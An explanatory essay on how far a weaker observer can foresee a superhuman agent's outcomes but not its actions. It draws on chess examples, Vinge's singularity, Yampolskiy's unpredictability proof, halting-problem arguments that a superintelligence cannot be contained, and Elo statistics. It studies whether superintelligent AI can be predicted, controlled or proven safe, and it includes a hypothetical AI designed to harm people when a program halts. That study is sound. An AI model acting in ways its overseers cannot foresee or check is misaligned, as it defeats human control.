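# Predicting what a superhuman agent will achieve without predicting what it will do

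## What is it to foresee an outcome but not the actions?

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much anyone can predict about a machine more intelligent than its makers. Some think nothing can be predicted, because forecasting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as good. Others argue that people who know the machine's goal can foresee the outcome of its choices, though not the individual choices. They usually give the example of chess, where a novice who could not guess the world champion's next move can still make a sensible bet on who will win. Some people go further and reason that if the machine's goal is all that anyone can foresee about the world after such a machine exists, then choosing that goal is the only way left to control that world.

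### Kasparov and Mr. G

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on AI, describes a puzzle about chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a short blog essay. He believed that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, played superbly, but he had no idea what moves Kasparov would make. An opinion about the world should lead its holder to expect some things and not others, so an opinion about a chess player that yields no expectations about his moves seems to have no content.

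Yudkowsky makes the difficulty worse by adding a second player, "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. If a weak player is asked what Kasparov would do in a given position, he can only name the best move he can find. Asked about Mr. G, he would go through the same search and name the same move, so his predictions for the two men agree in every position. He still thinks Kasparov is the better player, and that belief cannot consist in anything he expects about particular moves.

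Foreseeing the outcome means having expectations about the game's final position, which is a win for Kasparov, a win for Mr. G, or a draw. (Yudkowsky treats resignation as a legal move that leads to a lost position, so these three results cover every game.) An observer who thinks Kasparov is the better player expects him to win, and the probabilities he gives the three results reflect how much better he thinks Kasparov is. Suppose one observer gives Kasparov an 80% chance of winning, with 15% for a draw and 5% for Mr. G, while another gives 50%, 35% and 15%. The first has a higher opinion of Kasparov, though both might make the same guess for every move.

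An *action* is a single choice by an agent, such as one chess move. An *outcome class* is a set of end states that share one feature, such as all the final positions in which White has won. Outcome classes are usually enormous. The forecast "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of positions and does not specify where the bishops will be. It still has content, because a vast number of other positions would prove it wrong.

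Yudkowsky's companion post from the same month, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), describes real ignorance of an opponent's next move. If the opponent has 37 legal moves, an observer who knows nothing can give each a probability of 1 in 37. This forecast isn't overconfident, since exactly one of the 37 moves will happen, as the probabilities imply, but it is nearly useless.

Even a poor chess player can predict a little about a champion's moves. Yudkowsky, who estimated that he played about two games a year, could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open by moving his king's pawn two squares than by moving his king's knight's pawn two squares. He could also guess that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move if he could avoid it. He was less sure that Kasparov would never leave his queen open to capture, because a weak player might miss the point of a queen sacrifice. So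 calling the champion's actions unforeseeable means only that the observer cannot confidently predict the exact move. He may still know a fair amount about which moves are unlikely.

### What the passenger has to know

Yudkowsky argues that he can forecast the result of Kasparov's game without forecasting the moves because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. A second example in the same essay isolates this knowledge. A visitor to an unfamiliar city accepts a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. At each junction the visitor cannot tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is confident that it will end up at the airport. He was confident of this before he got in, or he would not have accepted the lift with a flight to catch. If the friend had lived on the other side of town, every turn might have been different, but the forecast would have been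 the same.

This is an odd way to predict something. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward, step by step. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, anyone can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn, but the same rule gives the face at minute 41 just as easily. The passenger can predict the end of the journey but none of the middle, and he can do so without knowing where it starts.

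He does need to know three things:

- The friend wants him to catch the flight.
- The friend can plan well enough to get a car across a city.
- The friend knows this city.

The first two are facts about the friend. Yudkowsky describes the last as a very abstract relation between the friend and the city, since the passenger can be sure of it without knowing a single street. The forecast depends on all three. A friend who secretly wants the visitor to stay another week may take a wrong turn on purpose, and a willing, sensible friend who moved to town yesterday may get lost.

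The friend's wish is an example of a *goal*, the ranking of outcomes that an agent uses to choose its actions. Kasparov ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The friend ranks arriving in time above arriving late. Planning skill and local knowledge are both part of *capability*, which is how reliably an agent brings about outcomes that it ranks highly, in a given domain and with given resources. Capability depends on the domain, so Kasparov has no special capability when driving in a strange city. It also depends on resources, since even the best driver in town has none without a car.

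One reader of the essay objected that we can predict a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without being able to calculate its path off the bumpers, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Others replied that this prediction does depend on how the ball moves at each step, because it tends downwards at every point and downward paths end at the hole. If there were a barrier around the hole, the ball would come to rest against it. One of them observed that water does not flow uphill for a while in order to flow further down later. A driver going to the airport, however, will drive away from it for ten minutes if the direct road is closed. The driver's goal is informative because the driver will take whatever route works.

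Another reader thought there was no mystery in what Yudkowsky described, because any control system works this way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can forecast the temperature of the room indefinitely, but you cannot forecast when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A control system varies its actions with circumstances so that the result stays the same, and an observer who knows the system is in place can predict the result without predicting the actions. The comparison fits the airport example well, since the passenger lacks only a map. It fits the chess example less well. Kasparov's opponent can see the whole position and knows all the rules, but he still cannot predict Kasparov's moves because he lacks the skill, and more information about the board would not help.

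Long before 2008, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described the general pattern in *True Believers* (1981) as one result of taking what he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett noted that chess is interesting because an opponent's moves are unpredictable unless they are forced, even though only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

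Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian who can track every particle in the neighbourhood and an ordinary human. Both overhear a Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. She is talking to someone who is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks them to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating the whole drive, including the braking at one junction that avoids a collision. To a Martian who had no notion of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett was asking what it takes to have a belief, and the people in his example are no cleverer than the human who predicts them. Yudkowsky applied the same kind of forecast to an agent much more capable than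 the forecaster.

### Where a stronger agent has room to surprise

Superior intelligence gives no advantage in some games. An adult who has worked out noughts and crosses never loses at it, and no intelligence could play it better. The kind of surprise in the Kasparov example requires a *rich domain*, one too complicated for the observer to work out the best action. *Rich domain*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, gives a fuller definition. A domain is rich, relative to some intelligence, to the extent that its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for that intelligence to find all the best ones, and to the extent that its known workings do not make it easy to rule out an event or show that a goal is out of reach. The entry sketches a scale of richness from noughts and crosses, treated as a pure exercise in logic, through chess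 and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

On that scale, a *real* game of noughts and crosses, played by two people at a table, ranks above chess and Go considered as pure logic. The companion entry *Real is rich* explains why by listing ways to win an actual game of chess that don't exist in the game the rulebook describes. A player can pick the move most likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy him until he makes a mistake, bribe him, drug him, or swap two pieces while he looks away.

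An agent can therefore be very hard for an observer to predict in one domain but quite predictable in a wider one. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a strong chess program. A novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he can predict its behavior in the room where they are playing, because he knows it will not reach out and knock the board over.

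### The wall across the future

The worry behind the chess case came from science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote novels, had published an early story called "Bookworm, Run!" about artificially raising intelligence. The natural sequel would have followed the first human whose intelligence was raised the same way, but Vinge never wrote it. In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he had once attempted something similar and that the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge accepted this. He had extrapolated from a technology in the ordinary way and arrived at a character whose thoughts no author could supply.

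Vinge later called this difficulty the "singularity". In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview with the magazine Lightspeed, he traced his use of the term to a 1982 conference panel, where he had argued that whatever followed the creation of superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He said that earlier inventions had consequences nobody expected, but people could understand them once they had happened. By his account, Mark Twain could be brought up to date on the twenty-first century in a day or two, but a goldfish never could. The term came from the physics of black holes, which let out only a few kinds of information.

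The best-known statement is *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper Vinge gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. *Singularity* here means the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which ordinary extrapolation is supposed to fail.

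Yudkowsky uses his chess case to argue that people can know something about minds better than their own. He asks whether his belief about Kasparov is "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance", and answers that it is not, because it includes a forecast about the final position that the game could prove false.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument after chess programs had surpassed every human player. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, and they discuss the argument on its website under the heading *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any grandmaster. Its human opponents can't predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it will win. They argue that as AIs that steer the real world become smarter, it becomes harder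 to predict exactly what the AIs will do and easier to predict that they will reach whatever destination they were steering towards.

### From prediction to control

Vinge's 1993 paper also contains the germ of a further idea. Having argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, he added that people would still be the ones to set it off, and that they were free to choose the initial conditions, much as a small push decides how an avalanche begins. He doubted that anyone would know which push was the right one. Combine his thought about starting conditions with Yudkowsky's about goals, and an argument emerges that runs from what people can foresee to what they can influence:

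1. A less capable observer cannot foresee exactly what a more capable agent will do in a rich domain, a claim that goes by the name of Vinge's Principle.
2. An observer who knows the agent's goal can foresee that the agent will achieve it.
3. So the goals of such agents are the only predictable feature of a world that they run.
4. So those goals are also the only controllable feature of that world, where *controllable* means that doing something now would change the feature in an intended direction.

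The Kasparov and airport cases concern only the first two steps. Steps 3 and 4 appear in neither the 2008 essay nor the Stockfish answer, and a person can accept steps 1 and 2 without accepting them. Step 3 adds the word "only", but the passenger who foresees the airport can also foresee that the car will use fuel, which isn't part of the friend's goal. Step 4 moves from knowing about something to being able to change it, but the same passenger may know to the minute when the sun will set without being able to change that.

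## Why can a weaker agent not foresee a stronger one's actions?

Vinge's Principle, the first step of that argument, is supposed to hold even for an observer who knows the stronger agent's goal. Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, gives the usual argument for it in its entry *Vinge's Principle*. The example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. You can't play that well, so you can't predict its moves. Programmers who want a program to play better than they do must therefore give up predicting its moves unaided, and the same applies to an AI that designs a cleverer successor.

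A weak chess player with a hidden phone can play at a strong program's strength by copying its moves, until caught. Kenneth Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, recalls that he resisted requests to work on computer chess until an accusation of such cheating arose at the 2006 world championship match. Regan is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, and his statistics on how often people choose the same moves as computers are the best available measure of how far Vinge's Principle holds in chess.

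### A proof by contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the copying argument as a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
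2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false.

The step from line 1 to line 2 is nearly sound. Someone who predicts that a central bank will raise interest rates can't raise them himself, but he can identify that decision, and the proof is about the ability to choose well.

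Line 3 needs more care, because the cheat with the phone makes the same decisions as the program without being any smarter. The Arbital entry avoids this problem by limiting its claim to prediction "without machine aid". One reader of the entry objected that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict every move. That is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute search for a single move. Capability depends on an agent's resources, so a person with a thousand years and enough paper is a much more capable chess player than the same person under normal time limits.

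A person can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy on a second computer instead of working through the program on paper. If the copy starts from the same state and receives the same inputs and random numbers, it will produce the same moves, and a faster computer will produce them early. The person doesn't need to understand anything about chess. The proof doesn't rule out this method, but it is often hard to use in practice because a system that acts in the world receives inputs that nobody can supply to the copy in advance.

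Line 5 establishes only that a person will get some of the superintelligence's decisions wrong, because the supposition that led to the contradiction was that he can predict its decisions in general. He could foresee 99 decisions in every 100 and still not be as smart as the superintelligence, if the hundredth was the one that mattered. The proof therefore allows for a great deal of successful prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

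The argument also doesn't rule out prediction when the best action is obvious. If your opponent takes your queen and you can safely take his in return, a beginner can guess what a grandmaster would do in your place. A beginner can also guess a perfect player's moves in noughts and crosses, though he may guess the opening wrong, since every opening move leads to a draw with best play and the perfect player may choose any of them.

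Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof doesn't support this, because it concerns only actions, and showing that complete safety is impossible would require an argument about outcomes. Somebody who can't foresee each action may still know that none of them will lead to a certain kind of result, as a chess player knows that his opponent's program won't make an illegal move.

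### How many moves can a strong player guess?

Yampolskiy suggests that the amount of surprise is roughly proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Chess allows a rough check of this, because players have numerical ratings and computers can examine every move they make. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) gives Elo ratings of about 1000 for a bright beginner, 1600 for a good club player, 2200 for a master and 2800 for a contender for the world championship. The chess program Stockfish 16 is rated 3544.

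Regan counts how often chess players chose the same move in real games as the first choice of a strong program (an "engine"). The count leaves out the first eight turns, which strong players often know by heart, and positions with only one legal move. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) fits a straight line to the results for players rated 2000 and above. The line gives a match rate of about 47% at a rating of 2000, 55% at 2500 and 58% at 2700, or one percentage point for every 64 points of rating. Extended in both directions, it reaches 0% at about −1000 and 100% at about 5400.

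The rate also depends on the positions. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used a statistical model of players at a given rating to project how often they would choose the engine's first move. Across several collections of games, the projections ranged from 48% to 55% for a rating of 2500 and from 57% to 66% for 3050. The highest figures came from tournaments in which humans and computers played together as teams. These teams steered their games towards what the paper calls forcing positions, in which only one move will prevent a quick defeat or preserve an advantage. The wider the gap in value between the best move and the next best, the more likely a strong player is to find the best move.

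A match rate is only a proxy for success at predicting an engine, because the players were trying to win their games, not to predict a computer's moves. A grandmaster asked to predict them might do better, because he knows that engines will defend ugly positions that a human would avoid. Or he might do no better, and name the move he would have played himself, as Yudkowsky's weak player did for both Kasparov and Mr. G. A move also counts as a miss if it differs from the engine's choice, even when the engine rates the two equally. And the positions come from games between people, while an engine playing its own games may reach positions in which its moves are harder to guess.

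Still, 55% is a reasonable figure for a strong player who sees each position as it arises and guesses the engine's next move. Over 40 moves, he would expect to get 22 right. If his successes are independent, his chance of getting all 40 right is 0.55^40, or about 4 in 100 billion. Even with a 99% success rate on each move, his chance would be only about two in three. Regan points out that successes in real games are not independent, because one forcing position often leads to another, and this makes a long run more likely. But if they were independent, the player would need to be right 84% of the time to have one chance in a thousand of predicting all 40 moves.

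Guessing 22 of 40 moves correctly would not make him close to 55% as strong as the engine, either. Many of the moves he gets right are ones any competent player would find, and the engine wins its games with the moves he misses.

Some of the uncertainty doesn't come from a difference in strength. Regan reports in notes for a University at Buffalo graduate seminar, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), that when the major engines analyse a position to the depths he uses, any two of them pick the same move only about three times in four. An engine that predicted its rival's moves by choosing its own would have about one chance in 100,000 of getting 40 right, again assuming independence. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb therefore can't be exact, since about a quarter of the moves remain surprising even when the players are almost equally able. For the same reason, a surprising move isn't good evidence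 that the player is cleverer than the observer. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour involve programs that are less competent than people overall but search among options people rarely consider.

Being stronger doesn't automatically let an agent predict a weaker one, either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the choices of Leela, a neural-network chess engine, with moves by ordinary human players. The strongest versions matched at most 46% of the human moves. One version matched 40% whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Leela was choosing good moves where the humans often made mistakes, so predicting a weaker player requires modeling that player's mistakes.

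Regan's model does this statistically. It takes an engine's valuation of each legal move, adjusts for the player's rating, and gives every move a probability. It can project how often a player of that rating will agree with the engine over a set of games, which makes it useful for detecting cheats. But the predictions depend on having an engine at least as strong as the player. The engine analysis behind the data has a strength of about 3100 to 3200, according to the Buffalo notes, and Regan finds that the measurements are good up to about 3100 and become noise above that.

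In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher on the board than professionals would normally play at that stage. Some commentators first thought the move might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, by four games to one. Move 37 shows that a stronger player can make moves experts don't expect, but it became famous because it was unusual. Many of AlphaGo's other moves did not surprise professionals.

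### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper applied an argument much like the one about Deep Blue to human history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, so none can predict the course of history. A person who could state next century's physics today would already have discovered it, just as a person who could state Deep Blue's moves could already play like Deep Blue. The physicist David Deutsch took up the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), distinguishing prediction, which follows from good explanations we already have, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet.

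This doesn't rule out all forecasts about superhuman AI. Such an AI would presumably discover things that people haven't, but a forecast needn't contain the knowledge it is about. "Kasparov will win" contains none of his ideas, and a novelist can predict that she will finish her book before she has worked out the plot.

A follower of Deutsch can answer that these are easy cases. Chess is a closed game, and in Deutsch's view a chess program calculates without creating knowledge. People have watched many novelists finish books and have a fair idea of how they do it. The less we understand about how an agent works, and the newer the ideas it needs, the less basis we have for prediction. This answer is partly convincing, but anyone who gives it concedes that how much we can foresee is a matter of degree.

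In an example from Yudkowsky, people in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. They would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physical facts that make it work. Yudkowsky calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it can win by means that we would not recognise as winning even if we saw them in advance. Chess players are less ignorant than this, since a grandmaster who sees a brilliant move can usually work out afterwards why it was good. An eleventh-century householder who trusted the skill of the person showing him the drawing could still have expected a cooler house. He would have had much more trouble predicting how cool it could get, because that depended on facts nobody around him knew.

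### What the halting problem rules out

Other arguments come from the theory of computation. They go beyond Vinge's Principle because they are about whether anyone can foresee the *outcome* of running an AI. The best known appears in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues. In a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, the philosophers Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how the argument works and why they find it too general.

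The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a checker existed, someone could make it wrong by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

An AI could be designed to run an arbitrary program and start hurting people if that program stops. A safety checker that worked for every possible AI would have to determine whether this one was dangerous, and therefore whether the program stops. No checker can determine that for every program, so no safety checker can work for every AI. The same conclusion follows from Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites. It states that no method can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour.

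But as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the same reasoning applies to calculators. One can write a program that adds correctly only if some other program stops, so no general method can tell which programs are reliable calculators. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only have to check the one they are building, and they can choose a design that is easy to check. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made this reply to Alfonseca and colleagues in 2021. The theorem does not settle whether a particular AI is safe, as long as its harmful behaviour doesn't depend on the result of running arbitrary programs.

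Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this proviso may be hard to meet. A highly intelligent system will probably be able to simulate any program, and they cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that large language models with external memory can already do so. An ordinary laptop can too, and people still write reliable software for laptops, so this ability alone is weak evidence that the proviso can't be met. But an intelligent agent acts on what it works out, so its behaviour, unlike a calculator's, may depend on the results of long and varied computations. Its builders therefore have good reason to expect that proving it safe will be hard, though this doesn't show that they must fail.

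Turing's theorem applies to every checker, including a superintelligence, so it can't explain why a weaker agent should have special difficulty predicting a stronger one. Large-scale behaviour can also sometimes be forecast when the details can't. Yampolskiy reports work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Some of these are so irregular that the only way to learn their exact future state is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that, for some of these, a simpler, coarser system reproduces the large-scale behaviour without the small details.

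### Can an agent predict its own decision?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer an argument of their own that does turn on intelligence. They imagine a target set of acceptable outcomes, for instance all those in which humanity survives, and a "prediction algorithm" that tells us whether a given AI will stay within it. They accept that we don't need to foresee every action, but they think it circular to get around the problem by assuming that we know the AI's goal. They then argue that no such algorithm can exist for a sufficiently intelligent agent:

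1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a prediction algorithm for such an agent, the agent could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that bear on whether it stays within the target set.
3. So there is no such algorithm.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define prediction as knowing the result of a deliberation before going through it. Their first premise rests on the intuition that someone weighing reasons can't find out what he will decide without weighing them. Popper relied on a similar idea when he argued that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, could predict its own future results. The premise doesn't require free will. They allow that an outsider with a detailed enough brain scan might foresee whether a person will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But if the diner tried to calculate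 this from his own brain states, it would take him far longer than choosing a dish.

The second premise depends on three further claims: that the algorithm would apply to the deliberations that affect whether the agent does harm, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any computational mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that a prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the agent it predicts. The second claim could fail if builders prevented the agent from running the algorithm or from seeing its own source code, which the algorithm would need as an input. The third could fail because the algorithm might be more complex than the agent without being intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody knows how to build an agent with such a specific blind spot, and that a complex but unintelligent predictor is pure speculation. Both replies fairly describe current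 engineering, but they don't show that either solution is impossible.

The first premise is even weaker. It is plausible if "the result" means the exact decision, but the prediction algorithm would reveal only whether the decision falls inside the target set. A vegetarian reading a menu may not know what she will order but be quite sure she won't order the steak. If a chess program that considers only legal moves could reason about itself, it could be certain that its search would end in a legal move, but it would still have to search to find out which one. Knowing the class of the result in advance doesn't remove the need to deliberate. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that a general intelligence can deliberate about anything, including whether to stay inside the target set. They would then need to show that nobody can build an agent for which that question is settled, and the premise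 about deliberation doesn't show this.

They admit they have no first-principles argument for the premise. They also concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, as when someone is fairly sure he won't have ice cream for dinner. Their argument therefore counts only against *provably* safe AI, not against probabilistic forecasts.

They try to cast doubt on those as well by citing a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which they take to mean that anything that successfully controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a superintelligence would then be about as complex as the superintelligence and just as hard to predict. This seems too strong. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C with a single switch, and its structure is nothing like that of the air in the room. Such a crude model is enough because the thermostat only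 has to control the temperature.

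## How can the outcome be foreseeable when the actions are not?

A strong player can guess about half of an engine's moves and a novice can guess fewer, yet both would bet on the engine to win. Their forecast can't come from combining their guesses about its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary second player whose moves look exactly as likely as the engine's, but which would lose. The entry uses the term for how we become less sure of an agent's actions, and surer of their result, as the agent becomes more capable.

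### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose you are playing against Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down the probability that it will play each legal move. If you know a little chess, you give sensible moves higher probabilities than moves that lose a piece for nothing. RandomBlue is a program that picks its moves at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

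In any position, then, you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue's only knowledge of chess is what you put into the list, and it doesn't make full use of that, because you would always play the best move you could find, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as you expect Deep Blue to.

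The idea goes back to *Expected Creative Surprises*, where a random player called RYK ("Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov") chooses each move with the probability that Yudkowsky assigns to Kasparov making it. Yudkowsky wrote that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make. Some readers thought he had contradicted himself, because if he were certain that Kasparov would never make a move, RYK would never make it either. One reader replied that "never" must mean "very rarely". That removes the contradiction but leaves the harder question of why RYK is so much worse than Kasparov if both make a certain kind of move equally often.

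If you give a queen sacrifice a 1% chance in each of a hundred positions, and your probabilities are accurate on the whole, Kasparov will sacrifice his queen in about one of them, and so will RYK. Kasparov will do it in the position where the sacrifice works, while RYK will do it in a random position, where it probably just loses a queen. Your probabilities get the frequency right but don't reflect which position makes the sacrifice work, because you couldn't see that.

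The list can also get the frequency wrong. Regan's statistical model of chess players could supply the probabilities for a RandomBlue. But *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) reports that an expanded version of the model gave near-zero probabilities to some moves that people had played. A random player drawing from that version would almost never play those moves, good or bad.

### Why a perfect reasoner could not hold both beliefs

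Arbital adds that you can hold these two beliefs together only because you lack *logical omniscience*, the knowledge of every consequence of what you already believe. No real reasoner has it, and its absence matters a great deal in chess.

The rules of chess determine who has won in every final position. Your lists give the probability of each of RandomBlue's moves in every position that could come up, and you could in principle decide all your own replies in advance. The probability of a complete game is then the product of the probabilities of RandomBlue's moves in it, and RandomBlue's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the games it wins. So if Deep Blue's moves really had the same probabilities, you would have to give it the same chance of winning.

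Nobody can do this sum, because with 20 options on each of 40 turns, RandomBlue could play 20^40 different sequences of moves, a number with 53 digits. You can therefore write sensible-looking lists of probabilities for Deep Blue's moves and be sure that it will win, without noticing that your lists imply it will lose. A reasoner who could do the sum would have to shift probability towards the winning moves until the lists agreed with the forecast. By then he would be finding those moves himself, so he would no longer be the weaker player.

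Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same gap on the website of If Anyone Builds It. The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, and neither a human nor Stockfish knows all of it. A better player knows more about it, so you can learn something new about chess from a move that surprises you, even though you already knew all the rules.

### Good surprises and bad ones

In Yudkowsky's example, you expect the rest of the game to go worse for you when Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, but you expect to win sooner when RandomBlue does.

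To see why, suppose your opponent has only two possible moves. You think the solid move has a 90% chance of winning the game and a queen sacrifice has a 10% chance, and that these chances are independent. Deep Blue can calculate whether each move wins. It plays the solid move if that wins or if neither does, so it sacrifices its queen only when the sacrifice wins and the solid move doesn't. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. RandomBlue, which draws its move from your list of probabilities for Deep Blue's moves, also sacrifices its queen 1% of the time.

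When you see your opponent play the sacrifice, its chance of winning rises from 91% to 100% if it is Deep Blue and falls from 89% to 10% if it is RandomBlue. You also learn from Deep Blue's choice that the solid move you rated at 90% must have been no good, whereas you learn nothing about either move from RandomBlue's choice.

If you didn't know which of the two you were playing, the sacrifice wouldn't help you find out, because both make it equally often. You would have to watch what happened next. How people interpret a surprising move therefore depends heavily on what they already think of the player. Kasparov wrote after the 1997 match that Deep Blue had refused to move to a position with "a decisive short-term advantage", and Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as finding in this "a very human sense of danger". He took the odd choice as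 a sign of depth. The commentators who at first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake reacted as you would to RandomBlue.

### Ten options

Nobody can do the calculation for chess, but it is easy in a much smaller case. Suppose an agent picks one of ten options. To an observer, each option has an independent one-in-two chance of leading to a result, A. The agent wants A and can see which options lead to it. If any do, it picks one of those at random. Otherwise it picks at random from all ten. The observer knows all this but can't tell the options apart.

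He therefore gives each option a 1/10 chance of being the agent's choice. He would give the same odds for an agent that picked at random. The random agent reaches A half the time. The informed agent misses A only if none of the ten options leads there, which has probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so it reaches A about 99.9% of the time.

With only three options, the observer has a 1/3 chance of guessing the choice, and the informed agent reaches A with probability 1 − 2^-3, or 87.5%. Other numbers of options follow the same rule:

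| Number of options | Observer's chance of guessing the choice | Random agent reaches A | Informed agent reaches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% | 99.9999% |

When the informed agent has more options, its choice is harder to predict but its result is easier to predict. Each extra option is another thing the agent might do and another chance that something will work. Extra options also make the random agent's choice harder to predict, but it doesn't benefit from them because it can't tell which ones are good.

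An informed agent that wanted to *avoid* A would also pick each option one time in ten, but would end up at A only about 0.1% of the time. So the observer could have the same beliefs about which option the agent will pick and still give A a probability of 0.1%, 50% or 99.9%, depending on what he believed about the agent.

His logic is sound in all of these cases, but he lacks ordinary information that the agent has about which options lead to A. The passenger on the way to the airport similarly lacks a map. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested treating the subject as a problem of asymmetric information, the economists' term for when one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't. This works for the ten options and the airport, but it works for chess only if "information" includes the consequences of rules that both players know. A theory that assumes logically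 omniscient players cannot represent that kind of ignorance.

### Forecasting from results

The observer of the ten options knows from the start that the agent can see which ones work. With a chess player he has to find out, and the usual way is to look at the player's past results. The Elo rating system turns those results into a forecast without anyone examining a single move. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

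E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and E is 1/2. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

E counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't the probability of winning. A player could average 0.91 per game by winning 91 games out of 100 and losing nine, or by winning 82, drawing 18 and losing none. Anyone betting on a win also needs to know how often the players draw, which the formula doesn't provide.

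After each game, the system changes a player's rating by K × (actual score − E), where E is the player's expected score and K is a fixed number that controls how quickly ratings move. If K is 20, a favourite with an expected score of 0.91 gains about two points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. To maintain a 400-point lead, he must keep scoring about 0.91 on average against such opponents. The updates therefore correct wrong forecasts as more results come in, and someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can use the ratings as well as a grandmaster can.

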